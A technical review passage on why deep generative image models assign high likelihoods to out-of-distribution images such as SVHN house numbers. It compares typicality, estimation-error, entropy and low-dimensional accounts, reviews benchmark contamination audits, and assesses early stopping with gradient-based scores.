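A classifier can estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) without a model of either density. If it learns to separate equal numbers of examples from P and Q, and c(x) is the probability it assigns to Q, then the estimate is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) uses this method to find unknown objects in driving scenes. Its examples of Q are objects cut out of other pictures and pasted into street photographs. An ordinary classifier becomes overconfident about features it has rarely seen, so the paper's classifier outputs a range of possible ratios for each pixel. Its false positive rate averaged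 2.5% over five benchmarks, the lowest of the methods compared.

Zhang and Wischik argue that such methods improve a likelihood-ratio test rather than repair a broken score. Thresholding the density is already a likelihood-ratio test with a constant in place of q, and the other methods replace that constant with a better proxy for q. They extend this account to classifiers that flag an input when its predicted label is very uncertain, as measured by the label's entropy H(x). This is the ratio test for a Q with density proportional to exp(H(x)) · p(x).

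As the last example illustrates, almost any score s fits this scheme. If Q has a density q proportional to exp(s(x)) · p(x), then s equals log(q/p) up to a constant, provided the product has a finite integral. Nearly every detector is therefore optimal against some out-distribution, so calling a method a likelihood ratio doesn't distinguish it from others. The lemma guarantees the best result only when the real out-of-distribution inputs come from the assumed Q.

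Bomatter and colleagues describe a detector that falls outside this scheme. It briefly retrains the generative model on the input it is judging and compares the likelihoods before and after. The second distribution then changes with each input, so there is no fixed Q against which the lemma could make the score optimal. Zhang and Wischik leave open which fixed proxies work against many different out-distributions. They suspect that real images work better than corrupted training data because real images have more in common with the out-of-distribution images in the tests.

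## Whether standard image datasets overlap at all

A narrow distribution inside a wide one can defeat even a perfect density model. Whether SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10 in this way depends on the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, which nobody knows. Zhang and colleagues call the view that it does the typical set hypothesis. The view consists of four claims:

1. The distribution that produced CIFAR-10 can also produce house numbers.
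2. Its density at house numbers is higher than at most of the photographs it produces.
3. House numbers still have a tiny total probability, which is why none turn up in the dataset.
4. A detector should therefore flag every input outside the typical set, including inputs whose likelihood is too high.

The other three claims depend on the first. The first is automatically true of a fitted flow, because the flow gives every image positive density. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote only about fitted models when they proposed the test in 2019.

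Researchers still use the hypothesis. *SCOPED* (2025), which describes a detector for diffusion models, defines out-of-distribution points as those outside the typical set. Bomatter and colleagues (2026) present typicality and estimation error as rival explanations.

### Typical sequences and the typicality test

The entropy H of a distribution is the average NLL of its own draws. A sequence of N independent draws is typical if its NLL per draw is within a small margin ε of H:

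|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 flips, the single most likely sequence is all heads.

| Sequence | Probability of exactly this sequence | NLL in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 3.2 × 10^−13 | 41.5 |
| 75 heads, then 25 tails | 3.8 × 10^−25 | 81.1 |

The entropy of the 100 flips is also 81.1 bits. With ε set to 0.15 bits per flip, the typical sequences are those with 66 to 84 heads. They have 97% of the probability but make up only 0.09% of all possible sequences. The all-heads sequence is not among them, because its NLL is about 40 bits below the average, and the standard deviation is 7 bits. A detector that flags high NLLs would rank it as the most normal sequence, while a typicality test would flag it.

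Nalisnick and colleagues apply the same definition to a batch of M images by comparing the batch's average NLL with that of the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M images from held-out in-distribution data and choose a distance that 99% of those batches stay within. Setting M to 1 gives a test for single images.

The model's entropy can also be estimated from images the model generated, but in preliminary experiments this made detection markedly worse. A perfect model would give nearly the same average by either method, so this result is some evidence that the model's typical set differs from that of the data.

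Images are also less regular than coin flips. For coin flips, the probability of the typical set approaches one because the NLL is a sum of many independent terms. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) know of similar guarantees only for log-concave distributions, which are single-peaked and include the Gaussian, and for certain stationary processes. Natural images belong to neither group. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a density model on ImageNet photographs and found that log-probability varies widely with an image's content. If that is true of the real distribution, the band of typical NLLs must be wide, and many images from other datasets will fall inside it.

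Wang and colleagues tested single images by how far their log-likelihoods were from the in-distribution median. The table gives AUROCs for PixelCNN++ and a multivariate Gaussian, both fitted to CIFAR-10.

| Model | SVHN, by NLL | SVHN, by distance from the median | CelebA, by NLL | CelebA, by distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

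The typicality test does much better on house numbers and somewhat worse on faces. Wang and colleagues doubt that the failure comes from a defect specific to deep models, because even a Gaussian shows the reversal. But a Gaussian models photographs very poorly, so the high density it assigns to house numbers could equally be an estimation error.

### The case against the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues reject the hypothesis mainly because it requires support overlap. They would not expect the CIFAR-10 distribution to produce a house number even in an infinite sample. They add that overlap would have implausible consequences, including that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly (their Proposition 2).

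In high dimensions, however, that consequence can be too small to matter. Suppose P is a sequence of 3,072 flips of the 75% coin, one for each value in a small colour image, and Q is the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Both can produce every possible sequence, so their supports are identical. The smaller of two numbers is never more than their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Since the flips are independent, this gives

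overlap(P, Q) ≤ Σ √(P(x) Q(x)) = (√(0.75 × 0.95) + √(0.25 × 0.05))^3,072 < 10^−60.

Sequences from Q contain more heads than sequences from P, so they nearly always have a higher likelihood under P. The AUROC is almost 0 for the NLL under P and almost 1 for the typicality test. All four claims of the hypothesis hold for this pair, but nobody would ever observe the unavoidable error.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Its advocates justify it as a small set that contains nearly all the probability. But replacing one typical sequence, such as 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. A test based on this new set would accept all heads as normal.

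A stronger objection, which Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, is that the typical set is not the smallest set with its probability. The smallest such set always consists of the most likely sequences, which a detector selects by thresholding the likelihood, as Bishop did in 1994. If the goal is a small set with high probability, Bishop's method is therefore better than testing for typicality. Members of the typical set are also almost equally likely, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why detection should require that. Li and colleagues point out that the typical set also depends on the coordinates, because its definition uses the density.

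Typicality tests are better defended as relying on a guess about Q. Excluding the all-heads sequence makes sense if one expects outsiders to come from a more heavily biased coin. Similarly, a typicality test makes sense if one expects outsiders to be smoother or simpler than the training images. This practical reason for using the test doesn't require the typical set to have any special status.

### Disjoint supports and estimation error

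Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the high density at house numbers to estimation error. They assume that the supports are disjoint, which can't be tested. They still have to explain why a model that generates plausible photographs, and never house numbers, would overestimate the density of house numbers so badly.

Their explanation is that a small mistake has a large effect on a small set. Let P be uniform over 1,000,000 elements, and let the support of Q consist of 10,000 others. A perfect model gives each element of P a probability of 10^−6 and each element of Q a probability of zero. Now move 1% of the mass from P's elements to Q's and spread it evenly:

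- each element of P has probability 0.99/1,000,000 = 0.99 × 10^−6
- each element of Q has probability 0.01/10,000 = 1.00 × 10^−6

Every element of Q is now more likely than every element of P, so the AUROC of the NLL falls from 1 to 0. The average NLL on draws from P rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats. With a smaller Q, the same reversal would raise it even less.

| Elements in the support of Q | Mass moved | Rise in average NLL (nats) |
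|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

A model that misplaced 1% of its probability mass would generate one foreign item in every hundred, which people would notice. For images, a far smaller amount is enough to produce high likelihoods on another dataset. Glow's average score for the house numbers in SVHN was 2.389 BPD. If the entropy of SVHN is 0.1 BPD lower than this, or 307 bits per image, a model could match Glow's average by placing only 2^−307 of its mass (less than 10^−92) on house numbers and distributing that mass as SVHN does. The model would never generate a house number, and no measurement of held-out likelihood could reveal the error.

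The example requires the support of Q to be much smaller than that of P. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for the problematic pairs, because many more pixel combinations produce a textured image than a smooth one. In the extreme case, the first pixel of a solid-colour image determines all the others, while an image of random noise can have almost any combination of pixels.

Like the typical set hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues' explanation combines high density with negligible mass, but it applies them to the fitted model instead of the true distribution. The absence of house numbers among a model's samples and the success of typicality tests therefore fit both accounts. If a model wrongly gives some foreign images very high likelihoods, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whatever the true distribution looks like.

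An experiment with PixelCNN++ shows that the training data do little to constrain the density a model assigns to other images. Zhang and colleagues trained five copies on Fashion-MNIST in the usual way and five more with negative training, which in this case raised the likelihood of clothing images while lowering that of MNIST digits.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of clothing | AUROC against MNIST |
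|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| Negative training | −1,562 | 1.000 |

The log-likelihood fell by less than 1%, while detection went from almost always wrong to perfect. The architecture can therefore represent a density that fits the clothing images well and is low at the digits, but ordinary training doesn't find it. This is good evidence that a close fit to the clothing images doesn't require high density at the digits.

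It is weaker evidence about the true distribution. The two kinds of model fit the clothing images almost equally well but give completely different results for the digits, so we can't use a good fit to determine which result is correct. Negative training also requires examples of Q, which are unavailable when a detector is meant for unknown inputs.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the true distribution. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated it as P, and generated outsiders by setting half of its hidden variables to zero. These outsiders have a higher density under P than ordinary samples. They then trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalized density, on 80,000 samples from the autoencoder. Both models gave the outsiders a higher density on average, but the energy-based model greatly underestimated the difference.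 Some energy-based models give SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, but this does not settle what the true density is, because the experiment shows that a model can also give outsiders too little density.

### Entropy, and how little overlap is enough

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by applying to the outsiders the formula that describes training, in which the average NLL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. For a model M,

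average NLL on Q = KL(Q‖M) + H(Q).

The outsiders therefore have the lower average NLL whenever

KL(Q‖M) + H(Q) < KL(P‖M) + H(P).

If the model is perfect, KL(P‖M) is zero, and the condition becomes KL(Q‖P) < H(P) − H(Q). A simple enough out-distribution satisfies this even if it differs considerably from P. With 100 flips of the two coins, H(P) is 81.1 bits and H(Q) is 28.6 bits. KL(Q‖P) adds 20.8 bits, so sequences from Q have an average NLL of 49.4 bits under a perfect model of P.

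A difference in averages does not by itself make the AUROC low. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to give a condition under which it does. If the outsiders' average NLL is lower by μ and the two variances add up to σ², an outsider has a higher likelihood than an insider with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the coins, this lower bound is 94%, and the actual probability is above 99.99%.

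Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that P and Q have the same support. They concede that if the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, KL(Q‖M) would be infinite and house numbers would have a likelihood of zero. Since fitted models give house numbers high likelihoods, they accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. The decomposition still holds for any fitted model that gives positive probability to house numbers, whether or not the data overlap. It explains why simplicity raises likelihoods once a model gives simple images any appreciable mass, but not why the model gives them that mass, so it is compatible with both overlap and estimation error.

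The decomposition also shows how little overlap the typical set hypothesis requires. Suppose again that CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers, so the exact NLL under CIFAR-10 separates them perfectly from photographs. Now suppose a mixture P′ draws from SVHN one time in a million and from CIFAR-10 otherwise. Under P′, the average NLL of house numbers is at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, above H(SVHN). If the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN by several hundred bits per image, a perfect model of P′ would rank nearly all house numbers as more normal than nearly all photographs.

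So a change that would usually go undetected in a sample of 50,000 images can move the AUROC of the true density from 1 to almost 0. Even if house numbers had a probability of only 10^−30, the penalty would be about 100 bits. The entropy gap is probably large enough to outweigh this penalty, since Glow's average scores for the two datasets differ by about 3,300 bits, but nobody has measured it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave the comparison to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

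This weakens the argument from implausibility. Someone who doubts that house numbers make up a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 can still accept the typical set hypothesis, which requires only that their probability is neither zero nor extremely small.

Experiments with added noise support the role of entropy. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images raises the AUROC of Glow's likelihood, and that the AUROC approaches 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.01. The noise leaves the digits readable but greatly increases the number of bits needed to describe an image.

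The same paper develops this into a detector that adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to the training data, as measured by a separate pretrained network. The detector works about as well when the flow is given only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the pretrained network, and the flow only measures the amount of noise. The result shows that likelihood tracks entropy closely, but not that the flow has learned what CIFAR-10 contains.

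### Simple images as low-dimensional sets

Kamkari and colleagues instead assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN images lie on two low-dimensional surfaces that never meet. They ask how a model trained on one dataset could give the other dataset's surface a high density without generating images from it.

Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two distant Gaussian clouds. The in-distribution cloud has weight 1 − δ and is spread out in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The other cloud has a tiny weight δ and is spread out in only one direction. The density at a cloud's centre is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its three standard deviations, so

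density at the foreign centre / density at the in-distribution centre = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε).

With σ = 1, δ = 10^−6 and ε = 10^−9, the density is 1,000 times higher at the foreign centre, although only one draw in a million comes from that cloud. Losing a dimension makes the cloud thinner, so it can be very dense with little probability mass.

This explains the direction of the failure. If the foreign images had more dimensions than the training images, a high density around them would come with a large probability mass, and the model would generate such images, which it doesn't do in practice.

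Kamkari and colleagues turn the explanation into a detector with two thresholds. It flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if the model's density around it extends in unusually few directions. For a flow, they use the Jacobian matrix to count the independent directions that the flow does not squash almost flat. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rises from 0.063 to 0.936, and with a diffusion model from 0.064 to 0.944. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC stays at 0.987. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate, and finding that pair requires examples of Q.

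Kamkari and colleagues say they disagree with Zhang and colleagues that poor fit causes the reversal. They observe that foreign images often have higher likelihoods than the images a model itself generates, so the reversal remains even when the comparison is with the model's own samples. This shows that the typical set account is true of the fitted model, but the model can still be wrong. If the two surfaces never meet, the true density at house-number images is zero, and any high value there is an error. Kamkari and colleagues describe the model as accurate except around a set of small volume, which is very close to the example with 1,000,000 and 10,000 elements. The two groups differ mainly over whether to call such a model a poor fit.

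### Models trained on a single image

An account based on estimation error still has to explain why such different models all make the same mistake. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), which ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Nearly every model gave smooth, uncluttered images the highest densities. The correlation between density and simplicity, measured by how small an image's JPEG file is, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer.

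Models could be correct to assign higher density to simple images within CIFAR-10, since those images may well have higher density under the true distribution. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained three models on the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and then on the single image that all three had ranked last. The table gives the correlation of each new ranking with that of the fully trained model. Where it gives two values, they come from different points in training.

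| Training data | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% | 0.80 and 0.94 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.13 |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

When the training data consist of one image repeated, the true distribution gives that image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of zero. All the test images lie outside its support, so the data provide no reason to rank one above another. The ranking that iGPT and Glow produce must come from the networks and how they learn.

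The experiment removes the main difficulty for the estimation-error account for these two models, because a shared preference for simple images would lead different models to the same mistake. It does not prove that this mistake explains the whole 2018 result. A model trained on 50,000 photographs has much more information about P, and its ranking could be partly right and partly biased.

PixelCNN++ is an exception. After training on one image, it ranks test images largely by how closely they match that image in colour and texture, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, is another exception. Its ranking of enlarged CIFAR-10 images was almost unrelated to those of PixelCNN++, iGPT and the diffusion model, although its ranking of larger ImageNet photographs followed the usual pattern. The rows for untrained models show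 that the preference is partly built into Glow, but that iGPT acquires it in training.

These results also complicate the evidence from Guth and colleagues, who found that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset assign nearly identical log-probabilities to the same images. This agreement rules out errors that depend on which images were in the training set, but not a bias that both networks share.

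Lu and colleagues also tested a 2018 explanation that SVHN gets high likelihoods because its pixel values vary less than those of CIFAR-10. They added noise of less than two intensity levels to SVHN, which lowered its likelihood below CIFAR-10's. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so differences in variance cannot explain why SVHN originally scored higher.

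The accounts make different assumptions about the data, and only some of them imply that a perfect model would fail.

| Account | Supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Would the exact NLL under P fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical set hypothesis | Overlap | Yes |
| Estimation error (Zhang and colleagues) | Disjoint | No |
| Entropy (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem) | Identical, by assumption | Yes, if the entropy gap is large enough |
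| Low dimension (Kamkari and colleagues) | Disjoint | No |
| Preference for simple data (Lu and colleagues) | No assumption | Not addressed |

The evidence for estimation error is the strongest, since negative training and single-image training both show that the density a network assigns outside its training data depends little on that data. But models can assign the wrong density to images of house numbers even if the supports overlap, so this evidence doesn't establish that the supports are disjoint.

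### Shared classes and shared support

Researchers who check benchmarks usually look for a different kind of overlap, in which out-distribution images show objects from the in-distribution's classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used as out-distributions for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

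| Out-distribution | Images showing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Contamination can be categorical or incidental. It is categorical when a whole class in the out-of-distribution dataset belongs to the in-distribution, as with the hayfields in Places, since hay is an ImageNet class. It is incidental when an in-distribution object happens to appear in an image, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

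Both kinds distort comparisons between detectors. If a strong classifier recognizes the aeroplane and accepts the image, the benchmark counts a miss, while a weak classifier that recognizes nothing and flags the image is scored as correct. On Species, over 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses contained ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO, a replacement whose 5,879 images they checked individually.

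*COSTARR* (2025) compares images from Places with the nearest ImageNet training photographs and partly confirms the earlier diagnosis of contamination. *ICONIC-444* (2026) adds that pretrained models may have been trained on images like the test images, which can make detectors look better than they are.

Shared classes do not prove that two datasets overlap in support. A Places photograph of a hayfield shows hay, which is an ImageNet class, so ImageNet's collectors would have accepted it, but their search might not have been able to find it. Many images in Species come from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, and may differ systematically from ImageNet's photographs of the same organisms.

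The reverse also occurs, when ImageNet contains images that show none of its 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an out-distribution from these mistakes. They examined 2,597 validation images, out of 50,000, that an earlier project could not assign to any class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the classes, while 962 contain an ImageNet object and 980 remain ambiguous. One of the 655, for example, shows a small fish called a Denison barb but is labelled as an electric ray.

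These 655 images belong to none of the classes, but they came from the process that produced ImageNet. If P includes such mistakes, and Q is P restricted to them, the support of Q lies inside that of P. On these images, p is smaller than q, so the distribution overlap equals the share of mistakes in P, which is at least 1.3%. If P includes only correctly labelled images, as in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, P and Q have no image in common. Whether P and Q overlap therefore depends on whether "in-distribution" refers to a source of images or to a list of classes.

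Every combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried missed at least 51% of the 655 mislabelled images when it accepted 95% of the in-distribution ones. For the strongest detectors built on ordinary classifiers, the miss rate was 3.8 times that on NINCO. Part of the difference may arise because NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector can exploit differences in how the two sets were collected. The mislabelled images lack that clue, but they are also unusually hard to classify, since the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already got them wrong.

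*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a related error in a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark treated memos as the out-distribution Q, although the detector's training data included memos, so the support of Q again lay inside that of the training distribution. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained it. Even before the correction, a simple classifier with labelled examples, and therefore information about Q, could separate memos from the other documents perfectly.

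Balachandran looked for the same symptoms in 24 standard pairs of datasets. Only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the out-distribution showed them, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two datasets rather than to a leak. The check detects classes that the model was trained on but that are labelled as out-of-distribution, so the absence of symptoms doesn't show whether the sources could ever produce the same image.

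CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a much more plausible case of support overlap than CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because the images in both come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Wang and colleagues removed the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10 and tested a PixelCNN++ model of CIFAR-10 on the rest. The NLL had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance. When both datasets come from the same source, the strong reversal disappears, but the NLL still fails to detect the change of subject.

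No audit described here reports a house number in CIFAR-10. But the ImageNet mistakes suggest that people who collect and check images let through at least 1% that belong to none of the dataset's classes. A house number is harder to mistake for a truck than a barb is for a ray, so the rate of house numbers in CIFAR-10 is surely far lower. The typical set hypothesis could still hold if that rate were one in a million.

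## Whether overlap grows as a model trains

Training a model can't change how often the source of CIFAR-10 produces house numbers, because that is a property of the data. Montazeran and Köthe nevertheless claim that support overlap between the in-distribution and the out-distribution increases as a model trains, and that this makes the NLL a worse detector, so they recommend stopping training early. Early stopping could help even if their explanation is wrong, so the recommendation and the explanation need separate tests.

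### What training can change

Training can change the score overlap, OVL, but not the support overlap or the distribution overlap. A flow's own support also stays the same and always covers every image.

Overlap can grow or shrink as a model trains. For example, let P be N(0, 1), Q be N(2, 1), and the model be N(μ, 1), where μ is the only parameter. Maximum likelihood training moves μ towards 0 from any starting value.

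| μ | Average NLL on P | Average NLL on Q | OVL of the NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.92 | 5.92 | 0.319 | 0.919 |
| 0 (fully trained) | 1.42 | 3.42 | 0.434 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1 | 0.5 |

In a run that starts at −1, the NLL falls by 0.5 on P and by 2.5 on Q. Inputs from both become more likely under the model, but the increase is larger for inputs from Q, so the OVL grows and detection gets worse. In a run that starts at 1, the OVL instead falls from 1 to 0.434 and the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.855. The supports coincide throughout both runs, and the distribution overlap stays at 0.317.

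Montazeran and Köthe support their claim by arguing that a wrong model proportional to p/q detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the true density does. This proves that some wrong models are better, but it is no reason to expect a half-trained model to be one of them, since training on P never uses the density q.

### A Glow trained on another Glow's images

The idea that a partly trained model can be the better detector goes back to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They wanted to compare a fitted model with the true density, which is unknown for photographs, so they treated a Glow model pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true P. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a second Glow model on these for 50 epochs, and used CelebA as Q.

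| Density used as the score | BPD on 10,000 new images from P | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The true P (pretrained Glow) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| The second Glow | 3.67 | 0.98 |

Because P is known here, the difference in BPD estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the second model. It comes to 0.22 × 3,072, or about 680 bits per image, so the second model is far from P. Under the second model, the CelebA images lost even more likelihood than the images from P did, which improved the separation. In the one-parameter example, moving μ from 0 to −1 has the same effect.

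The experiment confirms that a wrong model can beat the true density, but it gives little evidence about the effect of training time. The second Glow was also a smaller network, with 24 coupling layers (the invertible steps that make up the flow) against 96 in the first, and it was trained on a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues report no later checkpoint of the same network, so the higher AUROC could come from its smaller size rather than from stopping at 50 epochs. They also tested only one out-distribution, on which the NLL already worked well.

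Distribution overlap can't explain the difference between 0.96 and 0.98 either. An AUROC of 0.98 means that the two distributions share at most 20% of their mass, and that the best achievable AUROC is at least 0.98 for both models. The true density does worse only because it ranks the images less well.

### Overlap and AUROC for traffic signs

Montazeran and Köthe measured the effect of training time more directly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs and used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of road sign photographs, as the out-distribution. The ceiling in the table is the highest AUROC that each OVL allows, 1 − OVL²/2.

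| Training | OVL of the NLL | Ceiling on AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 0.8357 | 0.651 | 0.6310 |
| 250 epochs | 0.8635 | 0.627 | 0.5502 |

The OVL rose and the AUROC fell, as they claim. But most of the fall in AUROC came from a worse ranking, since the ceiling on the AUROC fell by only 0.024 while the AUROC itself fell by 0.081. After 50 epochs, ranking images by NLL worked almost as well as the score distributions allowed, but after 250 epochs it no longer did. An OVL of 0.8635 guarantees that some ordering of the final NLL values has an AUROC of at least 0.568, so always treating a higher NLL as more anomalous had become a poor way to use the score.

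OVL is also a misleading measure of how well the NLL works, because it doesn't depend on which distribution has the higher scores. When Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.064, the OVL is at most 0.36. That is far less overlap than for the traffic signs, but the detector is much worse because the scores are well separated in the wrong order, so more overlap would improve it.

### Scores based on gradients

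The main results in the same paper concern a different score, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, asked how much a trained model would improve if someone added the test input to its training data. They approximated the answer by

g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x),

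where g(x) is the gradient at the test input and F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of g gᵀ over the training data. F has a row and a column for every parameter, often millions of each, so they had to approximate its inverse.

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, simplified this to the length of the gradient in each layer of the network. Montazeran and Köthe use their method. For layer l, they compute

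S_l(x) = log ‖g_l(x)‖²

and find its mean μ_l and standard deviation σ_l on in-distribution images that the model did not train on. The anomaly score is the sum over all layers of

(S_l(x) − μ_l)² / (2σ_l²),

plus a constant. A gradient that is unusually short therefore counts as anomalous, just like one that is unusually long.

For the model N(θ, 1), the gradient of the log-likelihood is x − θ. After training on N(0, 1), θ is 0 and the score uses log x², which has a mean of −1.27 and a standard deviation of 2.22 under P. The input 0.05 gives −5.99, about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean. This input would rank among the most normal by NLL, but it is suspicious by the gradient score. The gradient score can therefore detect a narrow distribution inside a wide one, where the NLL fails even with a perfect model.

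The gradient score also avoids the objection that densities depend on the choice of coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues prove that the gradient stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change only adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on x but not on the parameters.

They justify the method by the intuition that, once training has converged, gradients are close to zero for training data and large for foreign data. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that the trained parameters are optimal. But at a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient has to be zero. In the example above, the squared gradient still averages 1 over inputs from P. The score depends on foreign inputs producing different gradients from in-distribution inputs at the same checkpoint, which doesn't require a fully trained model.

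### Gains and losses from stopping early

Montazeran and Köthe tested the gradient score on five colour datasets, using each in turn as the in-distribution and the other four as out-distributions. ImageNet32 is ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table lists some of the largest changes when the detector classifies one image at a time.

| In-distribution | Out-distribution | AUROC, partly trained | AUROC, fully trained |
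|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.983 (epoch 10) | 0.909 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (epoch 10) | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.541 (epoch 100) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 (epoch 100) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.589 (epoch 100) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.895 (epoch 40) | 0.999 |

The partly trained model has the higher AUROC in 16 of the 20 pairs, but only seven pairs improve by more than 0.01. Three get worse by more than 0.01, and the average gain is about 0.01. The saving in computing time is more impressive, since with SVHN as the in-distribution, 10 epochs gave a better detector than 250.

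The histograms of the gradient score don't show that overlap generally grows during training either. For batches of five images, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores widened during training on CelebA and ImageNet32, but closed and became an overlap on SVHN and GTSRB. Montazeran and Köthe relate this difference to the complexity of the training images and suggest that the detector relies mainly on low-level features such as textures.

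The gradient scores also show that the OVL of the NLL is a poor measure of how much the data overlap. Gradient scores from a Glow fully trained on GTSRB separated GTSRB from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.922, so the two sources share at most about 39% of their mass (ignoring sampling error). The OVL of the NLL for the same pair was 84% to 86%. At least half of the NLL overlap therefore comes from the model and the score, not from the data.

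The choice of epoch makes the gains look more reliable than they are. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten checkpoints between epochs 1 and 150 and picked one for each in-distribution and batch size. For CIFAR-10, they picked epoch 100 for single images and epoch 50 for batches of five. They present the results as the highest AUROCs across training, which can only be found by testing on the out-distributions. They give no rule for choosing the epochs from in-distribution data.

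Picking the best of several checkpoints produces an apparent gain even when training time makes no difference. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best AUROC would exceed the final epoch's by about 0.015 on average. The actual variation is unknown. This effect is too small to explain the gains on SVHN, but it could explain many of the smaller gains.

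There is evidence from text classification that such variation matters. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tested detectors at several points in the classifiers' training and with three random seeds. After accounting for variation between checkpoints and seeds, they found that some earlier methods performed about equally well. Their models were classifiers rather than density models, but a difference between two checkpoints from one density model's training run could also reflect this kind of variation.

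### Why training can help or hurt

Training on P also changes the likelihood of images that P never produces, because the same parameters determine both. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the log-likelihood over the training data. A small training step of size η along ḡ changes the log-likelihood of any input y by approximately

η g(y) · ḡ.

*EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this product to explain why a model fits some inputs before others. An input becomes more likely if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average gradient of the training data. House numbers and photographs both contain smooth regions and edges, so a step that helps the model predict these in photographs will probably also raise the likelihood of house numbers.

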